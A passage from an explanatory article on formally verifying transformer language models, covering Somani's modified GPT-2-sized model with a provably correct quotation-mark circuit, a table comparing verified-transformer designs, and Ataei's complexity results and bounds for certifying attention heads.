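BandNorm was unreliable for these proofs. When Somani retrained the network, the verifier returned "unknown" for half the inputs in each task, even for changes of 0.001. It could complete a proof only if the changes stayed within one linear piece of BandNorm. Training a network without normalisation solved the problem and reduced the number of constraints per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000.

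At the size of GPT-2, the standard model had a perplexity of 23.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Sparsemax and LeakyReLU together raised it to 24.5, while BandNorm alone raised it to 27.6. Gradually removing normalisation from the model with sparsemax and LeakyReLU gave a perplexity of 24.7.

Even with these changes, directly verifying circuits from the large model remained intractable, because attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. It was also hard to find small circuits that were always right. A quotation-mark circuit gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only with all 144 attention heads.

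To build a circuit that could be checked, Somani then replaced the query-key calculations in two attention heads with fixed rules based only on which tokens appear and where, and trained only the remaining weights of those heads. One of the heads was unnecessary, so the final circuit runs from the embeddings through the first feed-forward sublayer and the other head to the scores for the two quotation marks.

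The remaining head's rule always selects the same tokens for a given prompt, so the verifier could evaluate the circuit with exact fractions. In 67 seconds, it proved that the circuit gave the right answer on 1,280 listed prompts. For each prompt, the answer also stayed the same when every coordinate of the final vector changed by up to 0.01. The modified language model's perplexity was 25.6.

The proof covers the circuit only on those prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The full model also has another way of doing the task, so a proof about one circuit doesn't determine what the full model will do. Before Somani replaced the two heads, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with both removed.

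The designs differ so much in what they prove that their accuracies are not directly comparable.

| Design | Constrained or replaced parts | What the proof covers | Parameters | Result, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Feed-forward sublayers | Chosen scores within each sublayer, for every hidden vector | 60 million | ROUGE-L 24.2, compared with 25.0 |
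| Newhouse and colleagues | All weights, attention, residual connections, normalisation | A Lipschitz bound of 10 for the whole network | 145 million | 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% |
| Gupta and Verma | All weights and attention | Changes of up to 36/255 around 33.1% of CIFAR-10 test images | 4 million | 75.1% accuracy, compared with 81.4% |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | Softmax, activations, normalisation, two heads' query-key calculations | One circuit on 1,280 prompts | About 124 million | Perplexity 25.6, compared with 23.0 |

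### Which part of attention needs to change?

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) helps to explain why replacing softmax was not enough. It examines how large a linear function of a single attention head's output can become. If the query is fixed, a verifier can compute this maximum exactly in polynomial time, even with ordinary softmax.

Let sⱼ be token j's score and vⱼ its value in the chosen reading. The output is the sum of all e^(sⱼ)vⱼ divided by the sum of all e^(sⱼ). It is at least r exactly when

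sum over all tokens j of e^(sⱼ)(vⱼ − r) ≥ 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and search for the largest r that satisfies the inequality.

If the query also varies, it affects every score at once, so the verifier can no longer treat the terms separately. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard when tokens vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. Somani's fixed rules remove this difficulty, but sparsemax does not. Distance-based attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its scores still contain the product of query and key, since −‖q − k‖² = 2q·k − ‖q‖² − ‖k‖².

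Word substitutions are easier. If each token comes from a short list, the verifier can try each possible query and then choose each of the other tokens separately. For the earlier 20-word sentence with three options per word, this avoids checking all 3.5 billion combinations. But this works only for a single head that reads the words directly. In later layers, every token's vector depends on all the words, so the verifier can't choose the vectors independently.

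Better bounds might also reduce the need to redesign attention. For cases where the query varies, Ataei developed a relaxation that accounts for how scores and values depend on the same tokens. Halving the allowed input change reduces the limit on the relaxation's error to about a quarter of its previous value. On every attention head of ordinary GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds cover one head at a time, so a proof about the whole model would still have to combine all 144 heads with the feed-forward sublayers and normalisation between them.
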